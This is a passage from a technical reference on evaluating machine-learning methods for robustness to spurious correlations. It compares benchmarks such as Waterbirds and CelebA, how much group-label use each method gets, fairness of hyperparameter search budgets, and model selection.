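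*Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) addresses the small number of groups. It takes 12 image datasets of subjects such as birds, plant diseases and aerial views, each with 20 classes, and redraws every image in 20 visual styles, such as clouds or a school of painting. Style is the attribute, so each dataset has 400 groups (20 classes in 20 styles) and the collection has 4,800. Researchers can choose how many classes and styles to include and how rare to make the minority groups.

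Mussard and colleagues used this freedom to repeat, on eight of the datasets, Idrissi and colleagues' comparison of seven methods. They picked $n$ classes and $n$ styles, then kept all of each class's images in one style and only a fraction $\mu$ of its images in every other style. The ranking of the methods changed with both $n$ and $\mu$. When minority groups were very small, methods that use group labels generally did better, especially resampling by discarding examples. With 12 classes and 12 styles, no method that works without group labels clearly beat ERM on any dataset.

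They suggest that greater diversity reduces bias by itself. But adding styles at a fixed $\mu$ also weakens the correlation, which could explain the reduction instead. With $n$ styles, the dominant style makes up $1/(1+(n-1)\mu)$ of a class's training images. At $\mu=0.1$ that is 91 per cent with two styles but only 48 per cent with twelve, and NMI drops from 0.56 to 0.22 for classes of equal size (calculated for this reference). Separating the two effects would require increasing the number of groups while holding the strength of the correlation fixed.

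The lowest accuracy among 144 groups is also a noisy score. On the harder datasets it was close to zero for most methods, which made them hard to tell apart. Mussard and colleagues propose selecting models by the average accuracy on the few worst groups instead. They caution that restyling can leave artefacts in the images, and that a painting style is a crude stand-in for an attribute such as race.

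### Matching the dataset to the question

Waterbirds is hard to avoid when comparing with earlier work. It has the strongest measured correlation in SubpopBench and does well on Bell and colleagues' tests. But it combines three types of shift, so a gain on it doesn't show which one the method handled. Citybirds is a useful check on whether a method has been fitted to the lake and forest backgrounds in Waterbirds, but it uses the same birds and group sizes, so it should not count as independent evidence.

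Datasets with a single type of shift are better for finding out why a method works. MIMICNotes isolates class imbalance. MIMIC-CXR isolates attribute imbalance, and even its smallest group has 7,846 training images. MetaShift has a spurious correlation but nearly balanced classes and attributes, though methods score so similarly on it that small differences mean little. Living17 tests generalisation to unseen subclasses. NICO++ tests generalisation to unseen combinations of class and setting, but its test groups have at most 50 images, so its worst-group score is noisy. ImageNetBG does little to distinguish methods. The three datasets with patient records from MIMIC are available to credentialed researchers under a data-use agreement.

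Supporting a claim about spurious correlations in general requires data with more than one labelled attribute, such as UrbanCars, and data with more than two classes, such as Spawrious. Stylized Meta-Album suits a study of how a method performs as the number of groups grows, provided that the researcher also controls the strength of the correlation. CelebA is large and well studied, but a researcher who uses it should be ready to answer the objection to its gender labels.

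Someone choosing a method for their own data should first count its groups, which takes minutes and yields NMI and both kinds of evenness. They can learn more by training three models, one by ERM, one with examples weighted by class and one with examples weighted by group. If weighting by class is enough to raise worst-group accuracy, the main problem is class imbalance, and CheXpert or MIMICNotes is a closer guide than Waterbirds. If only weighting by group helps, the attribute matters and the spurious-correlation datasets are relevant. If neither helps, a high rank on Waterbirds is weak evidence that a method will work, and collecting more examples from the failing group may be a better use of time. The low $K$ of Dollar Street suggests that this is the case for household objects across regions.

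## Deciding which group labels each method may use

Datasets rarely come with group labels. Someone has to look at each photograph and record its background, or ask each patient for their race, and for some attributes this is too expensive or raises privacy concerns. Methods differ in how many of these labels they need, so a fair comparison must first specify which labels each method may use. Yang and colleagues use three settings, with group labels available for both the training and validation data, for the validation data only, or for neither.

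A method can use group labels to fit the model, to choose among fitted models, or both. Its score therefore depends partly on how it uses the labels, and ranking scores from different label settings confuses this effect with the effect of the method. On Waterbirds in 2023, LISA with all the labels scored 88.7 per cent worst-group accuracy and reweighting with none scored 71.9, a gap of 16.8 points. When both had all the labels, the gap was 1.8 points. A comparison across settings is informative about the methods only if the one with fewer labels scores higher.

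### What the methods become without labels

When methods use class labels in place of group labels, reweighting balances the classes, and GroupDRO gives more weight to whichever class has the higher loss. Neither can correct an imbalance within a class.

In ordinary training on Waterbirds, waterbirds on land carry 1.2 per cent of the total weight. Weighting by group raises their share to 25 per cent, but weighting by class raises it only to 2.5 per cent, because 95 per cent of waterbirds are still on water. The share of landbirds on water falls from 3.8 to 2.5 per cent. The background still matches the class for 95 per cent of the weighted data, so it predicts the class as well as before. In CelebA, where blond people are the rarer class, weighting by class roughly triples the share of blond men, from 0.9 to 2.9 per cent (all figures calculated for this reference).

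LISA changes more, because without attribute labels it cannot find the pairs it is meant to blend. It becomes Mixup, an older method that blends randomly chosen training examples and their labels. The LISA and Mixup rows in SubpopBench's no-label table are therefore identical. Even the standard deviations match on all 12 datasets, although the search ranges for the two methods' mixing parameters differ, so both rows presumably report the same runs. The table thus lists 17 methods but compares 16 distinct ones.

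Reweighting can also be equivalent to ERM. Every class is equally common in ImageNetBG and Living17, so weighting by class changes nothing and the two methods have the same scores.

### What the labels are worth

The next table gives WGA in per cent for eight SubpopBench methods in the three settings:

| Method | Waterbirds, all labels | Waterbirds, validation only | Waterbirds, none | CelebA, all labels | CelebA, validation only | CelebA, none |
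|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 62.6 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| JTT | 72.0 | 71.0 | 71.2 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 48.3 |
| GroupDRO | 78.6 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 89.0 | 78.5 | 68.3 |
| Resampling | 77.7 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 | 74.1 |
| Reweighting | 86.9 | 72.5 | 71.9 | 89.7 | 81.5 | 69.6 |
| LISA | 88.7 | 78.2 | 77.5 | 86.5 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| CRT | 79.7 | 76.3 | 76.3 | 87.2 | 70.4 | 69.6 |
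| DFR | 91.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 90.4 | 86.3 | 73.7 |

When all group labels are removed, the worst-group accuracy of reweighting falls by 15.0 points on Waterbirds and 20.1 on CelebA. LISA's falls by 11.2 and 28.7 points. DFR's falls by only 2.0 points on Waterbirds, but by 16.7 on CelebA.

The ranking of the methods also changes with the labels available. LISA's average WGA over nine datasets goes from ten points above ERM's with all labels to just below it with none, while DFR moves from seventh place to first (calculated for this reference). The average leaves out MIMICNotes, CXRMultisite and Living17 because their WGA in SubpopBench's summary tables doesn't match the datasets' own tables. For example, ERM's WGA on CXRMultisite with all labels is 50.1 per cent in the summary table but 0.0 in the detailed one.

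These drops reflect changes in model selection as well as in the training labels available. With all labels, Yang and colleagues chose models by WGA on the test set (oracle selection). In the other two settings, they used validation WGA or worst-class accuracy. ERM never trains on group labels, so its fall from 62.6 to 57.6 on CelebA must come from selection. The same is true of its fall from 81.0 to 76.8 on ImageNetBG, which has no attribute labels in any setting.

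Reweighting weights by class in both the second and third settings, so its training is the same in each. The 11.9 points it loses between them on CelebA are therefore also due to selection. On Waterbirds it loses only 0.6 points, probably because the validation sets are made up differently. In CelebA's validation set, only 182 of the 3,056 blond people are men. A model that misclassified all of them could still have 94 per cent accuracy on the blond class, so worst-class accuracy barely reflects the failure. In Waterbirds' validation set, the rare combinations make up half of each class, so the same failure would halve the class's accuracy.

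"No group labels in training" is an incomplete description because a method may still use labels for selection. On CelebA, JTT beat ERM by 8.4 points when validation labels were available for selection, though with a standard deviation of 11.9, and trailed it by 9.3 points when they were not. Idrissi and colleagues stress that all seven methods they compare, including those that train without group labels, need a labelled validation set.

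They selected every model by validation WGA and ran each kind of balancing by class and by group, so their experiments also isolate the effect of using group labels in training better than SubpopBench does. In 2021, sampling equally from every group gave an average WGA of 78.4 per cent over four datasets, compared with 76.2 per cent for sampling equally from every class.

With discarding, the difference was 9.2 points (78.8 per cent versus 69.6 per cent). Discarding by class can make matters worse. On Waterbirds, it cuts the number of landbirds to match the number of waterbirds, which removes about 128 of the 184 landbirds on water (calculated for this reference) and leaves the correlation between bird type and background intact.

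On Waterbirds alone, Idrissi and colleagues found group-balanced sampling only 1.5 points better than class-balanced sampling, while reweighting in SubpopBench loses 14.4 points between the first two settings. Oracle selection may account for some of this difference. But Idrissi and colleagues' ERM scored 85.5 per cent, against 69.1 in SubpopBench, which left less room for group labels to improve accuracy. How much group labels help depends partly on how well the baseline is tuned.

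### Why DFR loses so little on Waterbirds

DFR uses validation labels to fit its final layer, while JTT uses them only to choose among finished models. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) describes the original DFR procedure, which splits the validation set in half. From one half, DFR takes all of the smallest group and an equal number of examples from every other group, fits a new final layer, and averages the results over ten such draws. It uses the other half to tune the strength of the penalty.

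DFR therefore also trains on images that the other methods don't. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice the 56 in the training set.

Yang and colleagues don't explain how DFR retrains without group labels, but under their general rule it would balance the classes. On Waterbirds, balancing the classes also balances the groups, because each class in the validation set is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

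LaBonte and colleagues tested this kind of retraining on four datasets, using held-out data without rebalancing, with balanced classes, and with balanced groups. The last is their version of DFR. The baseline is class-balanced ERM trained on the training and held-out data together, so that it has no less data than the others. The second column shows the smallest group's share of the held-out data after class balancing (calculated for this reference), and the columns after it give WGA in per cent.

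| Dataset | Smallest group's share | ERM | Retrained as is | Classes balanced | Groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 25.0% | 81.9 | 88.0 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| CivilComments, 4 groups | 18.6% | 61.4 | 57.6 | 80.4 | 81.8 |
| CelebA | 3.0% | 67.2 | 41.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% | 69.2 | 64.6 | 64.7 | 70.8 |

Balancing the classes works about as well as balancing the groups on the two datasets where it nearly balances the groups anyway, but it falls well short on the other two, CelebA and MultiNLI. Retraining on the held-out validation data without rebalancing it beats the baseline only on Waterbirds. LaBonte and colleagues point out that Waterbirds is the only one of the four datasets whose validation and test data have a different distribution from the training data, so a method that trains on the validation set can improve there without balancing anything.

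This explains most of the puzzle in SubpopBench. DFR loses little accuracy on Waterbirds without group labels because the split already has the balance that the labels would have provided. The CelebA split lacks that balance, and DFR falls to 73.7 per cent there, the same figure as LaBonte and colleagues' class-balanced retraining.

Background balance may not account for all of DFR's lead, however. CRT also retrains the final layer with balanced classes, but on the training data. Without group labels, it scores 76.3 per cent on Waterbirds against DFR's 89.0. Some of that gap could come from DFR's use of images that the network has not already fitted. LaBonte and colleagues set aside a random 5 per cent of the training data, trained by class-balanced ERM on the rest, and retrained the final layer on the part set aside. They used no group labels and tuned nothing. On Waterbirds, CelebA and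 CivilComments, this beat class-balanced ERM trained on all the data by up to 17 points, even though the part set aside was as unbalanced as the rest. For the Waterbirds training set, that part would contain about 240 images, only about three of them showing waterbirds on land (calculated for this reference). They leave open why the method works. On MultiNLI it lowered WGA, probably because ERM there still benefited from more data.

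### Getting by with few labels

There are many options between using no group labels and using a fully labelled validation set. LaBonte and colleagues started from a group-balanced retraining set and replaced part of the worst group with other examples of the same class. On CelebA, for instance, they started with 92 people in each group and changed the blond groups to 23 men and 161 women. On average over the four datasets, the first quarter of the worst-group data produced 67 per cent of the total gain over ERM.

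They also proposed selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which looks for useful examples without using group labels. Its best version picks the held-out examples on which a fully trained model and a copy saved early in training disagree most, obtains their class labels, and finetunes the final layer on those examples. SELF scored 93.0 per cent on Waterbirds, 83.9 on CelebA, 79.1 on CivilComments and 70.7 on MultiNLI. These scores are close to DFR's on all four, and SELF used less than 3 per cent of the held-out class labels.

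Using disagreement avoids JTT's assumption that an early model's mistakes fall mostly in the rare groups. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell during training, so the early model did better on the worst group than the later one. A version of SELF that selected the early model's mistakes scored only 65.8 per cent there.

The choice of examples may matter less than it seems, though. Picking held-out examples at random gave 80.2 per cent on CelebA, with a standard deviation of 6.4, and 80.5 on CivilComments. All versions of SELF, including the random one, used group labels for model selection, while plain class-balanced retraining used none. Part of SELF's advantage over it on CelebA could therefore come from model selection. LaBonte and colleagues report that SELF still performs well with only 1 per cent of those labels. On CelebA, a random 1 per cent would be about 99 faces, including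 about one blond man (calculated for this reference). The result therefore probably means that SELF's settings matter little, rather than that so few labels are enough to choose them well.

### Declaring the label budget

A tick or a cross in a "group labels" column cannot convey these differences. LaBonte and colleagues' own table marks SELF as needing no group annotations and mentions the selection labels in the caption. A better declaration would give the number of group labels, the split they belong to, and whether the method used them for fitting or only for selection. For CelebA it might look like this (calculated for this reference from the sizes of the splits, with selection by validation WGA where labels are used):

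| Method | Group labels for fitting | Group labels for selection |
|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 162,770 training | 19,867 validation |
| JTT | None | 19,867 validation |
| DFR, original version | About 9,930 validation, of which 368 enter each fit | About 9,930 validation |
| SELF | None | About 9,930 validation |
| Class-balanced retraining | None | None |

The counts matter because "validation only" can still require a lot of labeling. MultiNLI's validation set has 82,462 examples, about 17 times as many as the whole Waterbirds training set. For DFR, the declaration should list the labels collected separately from those used in the fit, since most of the collecting goes into finding the rare group. Annotators who already know the classes can avoid much of that work. To find the roughly 90 blond men in half of CelebA's validation set, they need to check only the roughly 1,500 blond people,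 not all 9,930 faces.

The declaration should also state whether anyone balanced a split by attribute. The makers of Waterbirds used the known backgrounds to divide the validation set evenly between them, so a method that trains on that set benefits from group information even if it never reads a group label. A researcher who wants a Waterbirds result that uses no group information can hold out part of the training data, as LaBonte and colleagues did. The researcher can also thin the validation set to the training proportions by keeping all 600 birds on matching backgrounds but only about 25 landbirds on water and 7 waterbirds on land (calculated for this reference). Either way, the researcher should run ERM and class-balanced retraining under the same budget as the new method, to show how much of its score is achievable without group labels.

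## Setting the hyperparameter search and its budget

After settling who sees the group labels, researchers must decide how much to search for good hyperparameters for each method. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is unusually sensitive to this decision. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM on CelebA in four ways: with default settings, with a strong penalty on large weights, for a single pass through the data, and with a small search over such settings. Average accuracy stayed between 94.6 and 95.8 per cent, while WGA ranged from 25.0 to 47.8 per cent. If researchers tune ERM less carefully than a new method, the new method can therefore show a large gain in WGA while the average accuracies look normal.

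### The two search protocols

Yang and colleagues' SubpopBench and the earlier comparison by Idrissi and colleagues both use random search, in which each draw sets all of a method's hyperparameters at once. The table compares the two searches. Batch size is the number of examples used in each update of the network, weight decay is the penalty on large weights, dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and an epoch is one pass through the training data. The epochs for SubpopBench were calculated for this reference from its steps and batch sizes.

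| | SubpopBench | Idrissi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Draws per method and dataset | 16 | 50 |
| Training runs | 1 per draw, then 3 for the winner | 5 per draw |
| Learning rate, image networks | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.00001, 0.0001 or 0.001 |
| Learning rate, BERT | 0.000003 to 0.0001 | 0.00001, 0.0001 or 0.001 |
| Batch size, image networks | 64 to 128 | 2 to 128, in doublings |
| Batch size, BERT | 8 to 45 | 2 to 32, in doublings |
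| Weight decay | Not listed | 0.0001 to 1, in factors of ten |
| Dropout, BERT | 0, 0.1 or 0.5 | Not listed |
| Training on Waterbirds | 5,000 steps (67 to 133 epochs) | 360 epochs |
| Training on CelebA | 30,000 steps (12 to 24 epochs) | 60 epochs |

Yang and colleagues also draw each method's own parameters. GroupDRO has one, the step size that sets how fast the group weights change in response to losses (0.001 to 0.1). DFR also has one, the strength of its penalty (0.01 to 3.2). JTT has two, the share of training that goes to the first model (0.2 to 0.8) and the number of times it repeats the examples that model got wrong (1 to 316). LISA also has two, while ERM, reweighting, resampling and CRT have none. Mixup's one parameter has an odd range, 1 to 10,000, which excludes the default of 0.2 listed beside it.

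Idrissi and colleagues fix GroupDRO's step size at 0.1 and search over both of JTT's parameters. Their seven methods on four datasets, with 50 hyperparameter draws and five runs per draw, require 7,000 training runs (calculated for this reference). That is nearly twice the number SubpopBench requires for 17 methods on 12 datasets without group labels.

### How ERM's score changes GroupDRO's lead

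Four studies have trained the same kind of network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, on the same two datasets. Their WGA in per cent is as follows, with the leads calculated for this reference:

| Study | ERM settings tried | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, GroupDRO | Lead | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, GroupDRO | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 | 3 | 63.7 | 91.4 | 27.7 | 47.8 | 88.9 | 41.1 |
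| Liu and colleagues, 2021 | 3 | 72.6 | 91.4 | 18.8 | 47.2 | 88.9 | 41.7 |
| Idrissi and colleagues, 2021 | 50 | 85.5 | 87.1 | 1.6 | 79.7 | 86.9 | 7.2 |
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | 16 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 9.5 | 62.6 | 89.0 | 26.4 |

Liu and colleagues took their GroupDRO scores from the 2019 paper, so the table holds three independent results for GroupDRO and four for ERM.

On CelebA, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy varies by only 2.1 points across the studies, while ERM's varies by 32.5. GroupDRO's lead over ERM is 19.2 points larger in SubpopBench than in Idrissi and colleagues' study, and 17.1 of those points come from ERM's lower score in SubpopBench. On Waterbirds, both methods score higher in the 2021 study than in SubpopBench, ERM by 16.4 points and GroupDRO by 8.5.

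The best ERM setting that Idrissi and colleagues found on CelebA was a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight decay of 0.1 and a batch size of 128, with training stopped after about 40 epochs. All five of their best draws for ERM used that weight decay and batch size. Neither of the two earlier searches could have found this setting, because both tried only three pairs of learning rate and weight decay, and on CelebA they combined a weight decay of 0.1 only with a learning rate of 0.00001. Sagawa and colleagues had picked the highest learning rate at which training was stable for each weight decay. This was a sensible way to save runs, but it left out the pair that later gave ERM its best score. SubpopBench lists no weight decay and stops training after at most 24 epochs.

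On Waterbirds, the best ERM setting used a batch size of 4 and stopped after about 257 epochs. That is about 309,000 updates (calculated for this reference), compared with 5,000 in SubpopBench, where the smallest batch size is 64.

Tuning is not the only difference between the two studies, however:

- **Training length.** Idrissi and colleagues trained for several times as many epochs, so some of ERM's gain may come from longer training at any weight decay.
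- **Selection.** The SubpopBench scores in the table come from oracle selection, and the 2021 scores from validation WGA. This difference should favour SubpopBench, so it cannot explain why ERM does worse there. Without oracle selection, ERM's CelebA score in SubpopBench is 57.6 per cent, which widens the gap to 22.1 points.
- **Repeated runs.** SubpopBench trains once per draw before picking a winner, so a setting can win through one lucky run and then do worse when trained again.
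- **GroupDRO's step size.** One study fixes it and the other draws it.
- **Code.** The two groups wrote separate implementations, although SubpopBench uses the same splits and image preprocessing.

Nobody has changed these one at a time, so we don't know how much of the 17.1 points is due to weight decay. Idrissi and colleagues provide a partial estimate. They repeated their search among models with a weight decay of 0.0001 and no early stopping, and ERM's WGA fell by an average of 9.4 points over their four datasets.

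### Why GroupDRO needs regularisation

Regularisation means anything that keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly, such as weight decay or stopping early. Without it, GroupDRO has almost no training loss left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues raised the weight decay penalty from the usual 0.0001 to 0.1 on CelebA and 1.0 on Waterbirds. With the stronger penalty, ERM reached 40.4 per cent training accuracy on the worst CelebA group and GroupDRO reached 93.4 per cent, so the gap in their test scores was already present in training.

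Stopping after one epoch had a similar effect. GroupDRO reached 88.3 per cent on CelebA and 86.0 on Waterbirds, while ERM reached 25.0 and 6.7. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help BERT, but training for three epochs instead of 20 raised GroupDRO from 66.4 to 77.7 per cent and left ERM at about 66.

Strong regularisation harmed ERM at the learning rates used in these experiments. But the same weight decay of 0.1 that gave ERM a worst-group accuracy of 37.8 per cent on CelebA in 2019 gave it 79.7 per cent in 2021, with a learning rate ten times as high and far more draws. Weight decay and learning rate interact, so a search that ties them together can miss the best combination.

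The 2019 GroupDRO scores also depend on an adjustment for group size. Small groups tend to have a wider gap between training and test accuracy, so Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a hyperparameter. At $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land but only 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land (calculated for this reference). The adjustment raised GroupDRO's WGA from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent on Waterbirds and from 86.7 to 87.8 per cent on CelebA. Neither later study lists $C$ among its hyperparameters, which may partly explain why neither reproduced the 91.4 per cent on Waterbirds.

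### Balanced data and the settings it needs

Idrissi and colleagues tested whether simple balancing can match more elaborate methods. The table gives WGA in per cent, the average drop in WGA when they allowed only weak regularisation, and the median training time per epoch, averaged over the four datasets.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Loss with weak regularisation | Minutes per epoch |
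|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 9.4 | 39 |
| JTT | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 9.9 | 74 |
| Sampling equally by class | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 6.5 | 39 |
| Discarding by class | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 8.5 | 19 |
| Sampling equally by group | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 12.0 | 33 |
| Discarding by group | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 1.5 | 5 |
| GroupDRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 10.3 | 39 |

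Discarding by group, also called subsampling, matches or comes close to GroupDRO on three of the datasets, though on CelebA it trains on only 5,548 of the 162,770 faces (calculated for this reference). The exception is MultiNLI, where GroupDRO leads the next method by 8.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too crude for this dataset. Negation words appear in about 7 per cent of the training examples, so the spurious correlation is mild, and discarding by group removes over 95 per cent of the data to get rid of it (both shares calculated for this reference).

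The column for weak regularisation shows why subsampling is easier to tune. When a sampler draws equally from every Waterbirds group, the network sees each waterbird on land about 21 times per epoch and each landbird on land about once every three epochs (calculated for this reference). It can soon memorise the 56 rare images, and it then learns little from them. On Waterbirds, the best model with group-balanced sampling came after 3 epochs and the best GroupDRO model after 6. With subsampling, the network sees every remaining image once per epoch. The best subsampling model came after about 175 epochs, and WGA stayed fairly stable through long training.

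A theoretical argument, limited to linear models that can separate the classes, also explains why reweighting needs regularisation to have any effect and subsampling doesn't. Without regularisation, logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest margin. The examples nearest to this boundary determine where it lies, so it stays in the same place whatever positive weights the examples have. Discarding examples, however, can move the boundary by removing some of the nearest ones.

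Idrissi and colleagues also liken early-stopped sampling to subsampling, because a network that stops training early has not seen all the majority examples. They say it has seen 44 per cent of them after three epochs on CelebA. But their formula gives 44 per cent after one epoch and more than 80 per cent after three (calculated for this reference), so the resemblance is weaker than they suggest.

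The learning rate mattered most of the hyperparameters in this study. On both image datasets, the five best draws for GroupDRO all used a rate of 0.00001, as did the five best for group-balanced sampling. That is the smallest value on the grid and a tenth of the smallest that SubpopBench allows for image networks. ERM did better with higher rates. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that high learning rates make ordinary training more robust to spurious correlations, and that they compare well with other hyperparameters and regularisers. Their experiments covered synthetic data, altered digit and object images, CelebA and Waterbirds. Tuning the learning rate on ERM and reusing it for GroupDRO, as Sagawa and colleagues did in their first experiments, may therefore handicap GroupDRO.

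### What a number of draws buys

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the search space gives good results. A single random draw misses that region with probability $1-p$, so the chance that at least one of $n$ independent draws lands in it is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For the best 5 per cent of the space, this chance is 56 per cent with 16 draws and 92 per cent with 50. Reaching 95 per cent takes 59 draws. For the best 1 per cent, the chances are only 15 and 39 per cent. (All calculations in this part were made for this reference.)

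A fair comparison of two methods requires their hyperparameter searches to be about equally lucky. If each search draws 16 settings independently, there is a 49 per cent chance that exactly one method gets a setting from the best 5 per cent of its own search space. With 50 draws each, that chance drops to 14 per cent.

The effect of a smaller search budget depends on how quickly scores fall below the best setting. If someone picked 16 of Idrissi and colleagues' 50 draws at random, the best of the 16 would on average rank third among the 50. This would hardly matter for GroupDRO on CelebA, where the five best draws lie within 0.8 points, but for class-balanced sampling on CivilComments the five best range from 52.6 to 68.3 per cent. In general the spread was smaller for methods that use group labels, so a small budget tends to put methods without them at a disadvantage.

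The formula also applies only within the chosen search space. SubpopBench's published ranges for ERM exclude a weight decay of 0.1, so no number of draws will find it. In the wider search, the best Waterbirds draws for GroupDRO and for group-balanced sampling had the lowest learning rate and the highest weight decay on the grid, so better settings may lie outside it. When a winning value sits at the edge of its range, the researcher should extend the range and search again.

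### Why equal budgets are not quite fair

Giving every method the same number of draws prevents the most obvious abuse, but it favours methods with few hyperparameters. Suppose each hyperparameter must fall within a particular third of its range. A method with two hyperparameters then succeeds on one draw in nine, so 16 draws give it an 85 per cent chance of at least one success. A method with four succeeds on one draw in 81, so its chance is 18 per cent, and it would need about 152 draws to reach 85 per cent (calculated for this reference). Real hyperparameters rarely need such precise tuning, and an extra one that hardly matters does not put a method at a disadvantage.

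The grid for image networks in the 2021 study has the same imbalance. It has 105 combinations for ERM and 1,890 for JTT, so 50 draws cover a large part of the first and less than 3 per cent of the second (calculated for this reference). JTT scored 4.1 points below ERM on CelebA. As Liu and colleagues point out, JTT with a repetition factor of 1 is ERM, so with good tuning and enough validation data it should do at least as well. But the smallest factor on the 2021 grid is 4, so the JTT search did not include ERM.

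SubpopBench allows a factor of 1 but requires JTT's first model on CelebA to train for at least 6,000 steps, or about 2.4 epochs (calculated for this reference). Liu and colleagues got their best result after one epoch. A longer first stage gives the model time to fit the rare examples that JTT relies on it to misclassify.

Giving a method a larger search budget than ERM can distort the comparison even more. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, ERM had three settings on each image dataset, while JTT had the same three, each combined with several first-stage lengths and several repetition factors. JTT led ERM by 14.1 points on Waterbirds and 33.9 on CelebA. Under Idrissi and colleagues' equal budget, JTT led by only 0.1 points on Waterbirds and did worse than ERM on CelebA. The true difference is probably between these results, since Liu and colleagues' search favours JTT and Idrissi and colleagues'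 favours ERM.

Sagawa and colleagues compromised by tuning GroupDRO's extra hyperparameter $C$, which had six values, at only one strength of the penalty. This gave GroupDRO eight combinations, compared with three for ERM. A full grid would have given GroupDRO 18 (calculated for this reference).

The number of draws is also a poor measure of how much computing time a method uses. An epoch took 5 minutes with subsampling, 39 with ERM or GroupDRO and 74 with JTT. Judging by time per epoch, subsampling could have had nearly eight draws in the time GroupDRO took for one. A researcher with little hardware might reasonably prefer subsampling even where GroupDRO's best score is slightly higher.

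### Reporting the score at every budget

Researchers can report the expected best score for every search budget up to the one they used, so that they don't have to defend a single budget. *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) proposes plotting the expected best validation score against the number of hyperparameter settings drawn. This requires no extra training, because the scores from one random search are enough to estimate every point.

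If $F(v)$ is the probability that one draw scores at most $v$, the best of $n$ independent draws scores at most $v$ with probability $F(v)^n$. Dodge and colleagues estimate $F$ from the observed scores and compute the expected maximum from it. Suppose that four draws of a hypothetical method A score 60, 65, 70 and 80 per cent, and four draws of method B score 68, 70, 71 and 72. The table gives the average best score over all ways of choosing $n$ of the four draws:

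| Number of draws | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 68.8 | 74.2 | 77.5 | 80.0 |
| Method B | 70.3 | 71.3 | 71.8 | 72.0 |

Method B is the better choice for someone who can try only one hyperparameter setting, and method A is better for everyone else. A table with only the final scores would not show this.

Dodge and colleagues' original estimator in effect allows the same draw to come up more than once, which lowers the estimate. For method A with two draws, it gives 72.8 instead of 74.2. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) criticised this estimator, and *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compares it with the unbiased alternative used in the table. Papers that report this curve for WGA should also state which validation score picks the winner, because that choice can change the curve's shape.

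A curve from one search still depends on chance. SubpopBench's three final runs don't measure this variation, since they all use the same winning hyperparameters. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) repeats the whole search, giving each algorithm five independent searches of 20 draws each and scoring it on a task by the median of the five results. Running five searches in SubpopBench's setting without group labels would raise the search from 3,264 to 16,320 training runs (calculated for this reference). A smaller study with a few methods on Waterbirds could easily repeat the search this way.

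### Baselines in papers since 2025

Recent papers do not consistently use the stronger ERM baseline. *NeuronTune* (2025), which proposes a method against spurious correlations, gives ERM 72.6 per cent WGA on Waterbirds and 47.2 on CelebA. These figures and the accompanying average accuracies match Liu and colleagues' 2021 results to the decimal, so they were presumably copied. The CelebA figure is 32.5 points below the ERM result Idrissi and colleagues reported that same year. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) takes the hyperparameters for all its baselines from earlier work, most likely SubpopBench. This makes its scores easier to compare with SubpopBench's, but any gaps in the original search carry over.

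Other papers do some tuning of their own. *Elastic Representation* (2025) compares its new penalty with ERM plus weight decay, which is the right comparison for a regulariser. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy (WGA) by 0.9 points from 78.9 per cent on one dataset, and by 7.8 points from 44.8 per cent on another.

*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) learns GroupDRO's step size during training, which removes one hyperparameter from the search. This could noticeably shrink the search, since a grid in the same paper over the step size and one other parameter has 20 combinations. But the paper tunes its baselines unequally, keeping DFR at its default hyperparameters while trying six settings for another baseline.

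Researchers can test the search on ERM before running a new method. With a pretrained ResNet-50 and a validation set that has group labels, ERM should reach roughly 80 per cent WGA on CelebA and 85 per cent on Waterbirds. If it falls far short, the first things to extend are the search ranges for weight decay and batch size, and the length of training.

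## Choosing a configuration and checkpoint

A hyperparameter search produces many trained models, and researchers must decide which one to keep. Each configuration (one set of hyperparameters) also yields a series of checkpoints, copies of the network saved at intervals during training. Model selection gives every candidate a score $S$ on the validation data and keeps the best:

$$(\hat h,\hat t)=\arg\max_{h,t}\ S_{\text{val}}(h,t),$$

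where $h$ is the configuration and $t$ the stopping time. The same score therefore decides both. On Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues trained 50 configurations per method for 360 epochs each, so scoring the network after every epoch gives 18,000 candidates per method (calculated for this reference).

### Why the stopping time matters

In their 2021 experiments, Idrissi and colleagues tracked worst-group accuracy (WGA) during training for the five best configurations of each method. WGA peaked early and then fell with GroupDRO and both kinds of balanced sampling. On CelebA, the best model with group-balanced sampling came after about 6 of the 60 epochs, and the best GroupDRO model after about 15. Some networks eventually classified every training example in the worst group correctly, but their test accuracy on that group stayed lower, so they must have memorised some of the rare examples.

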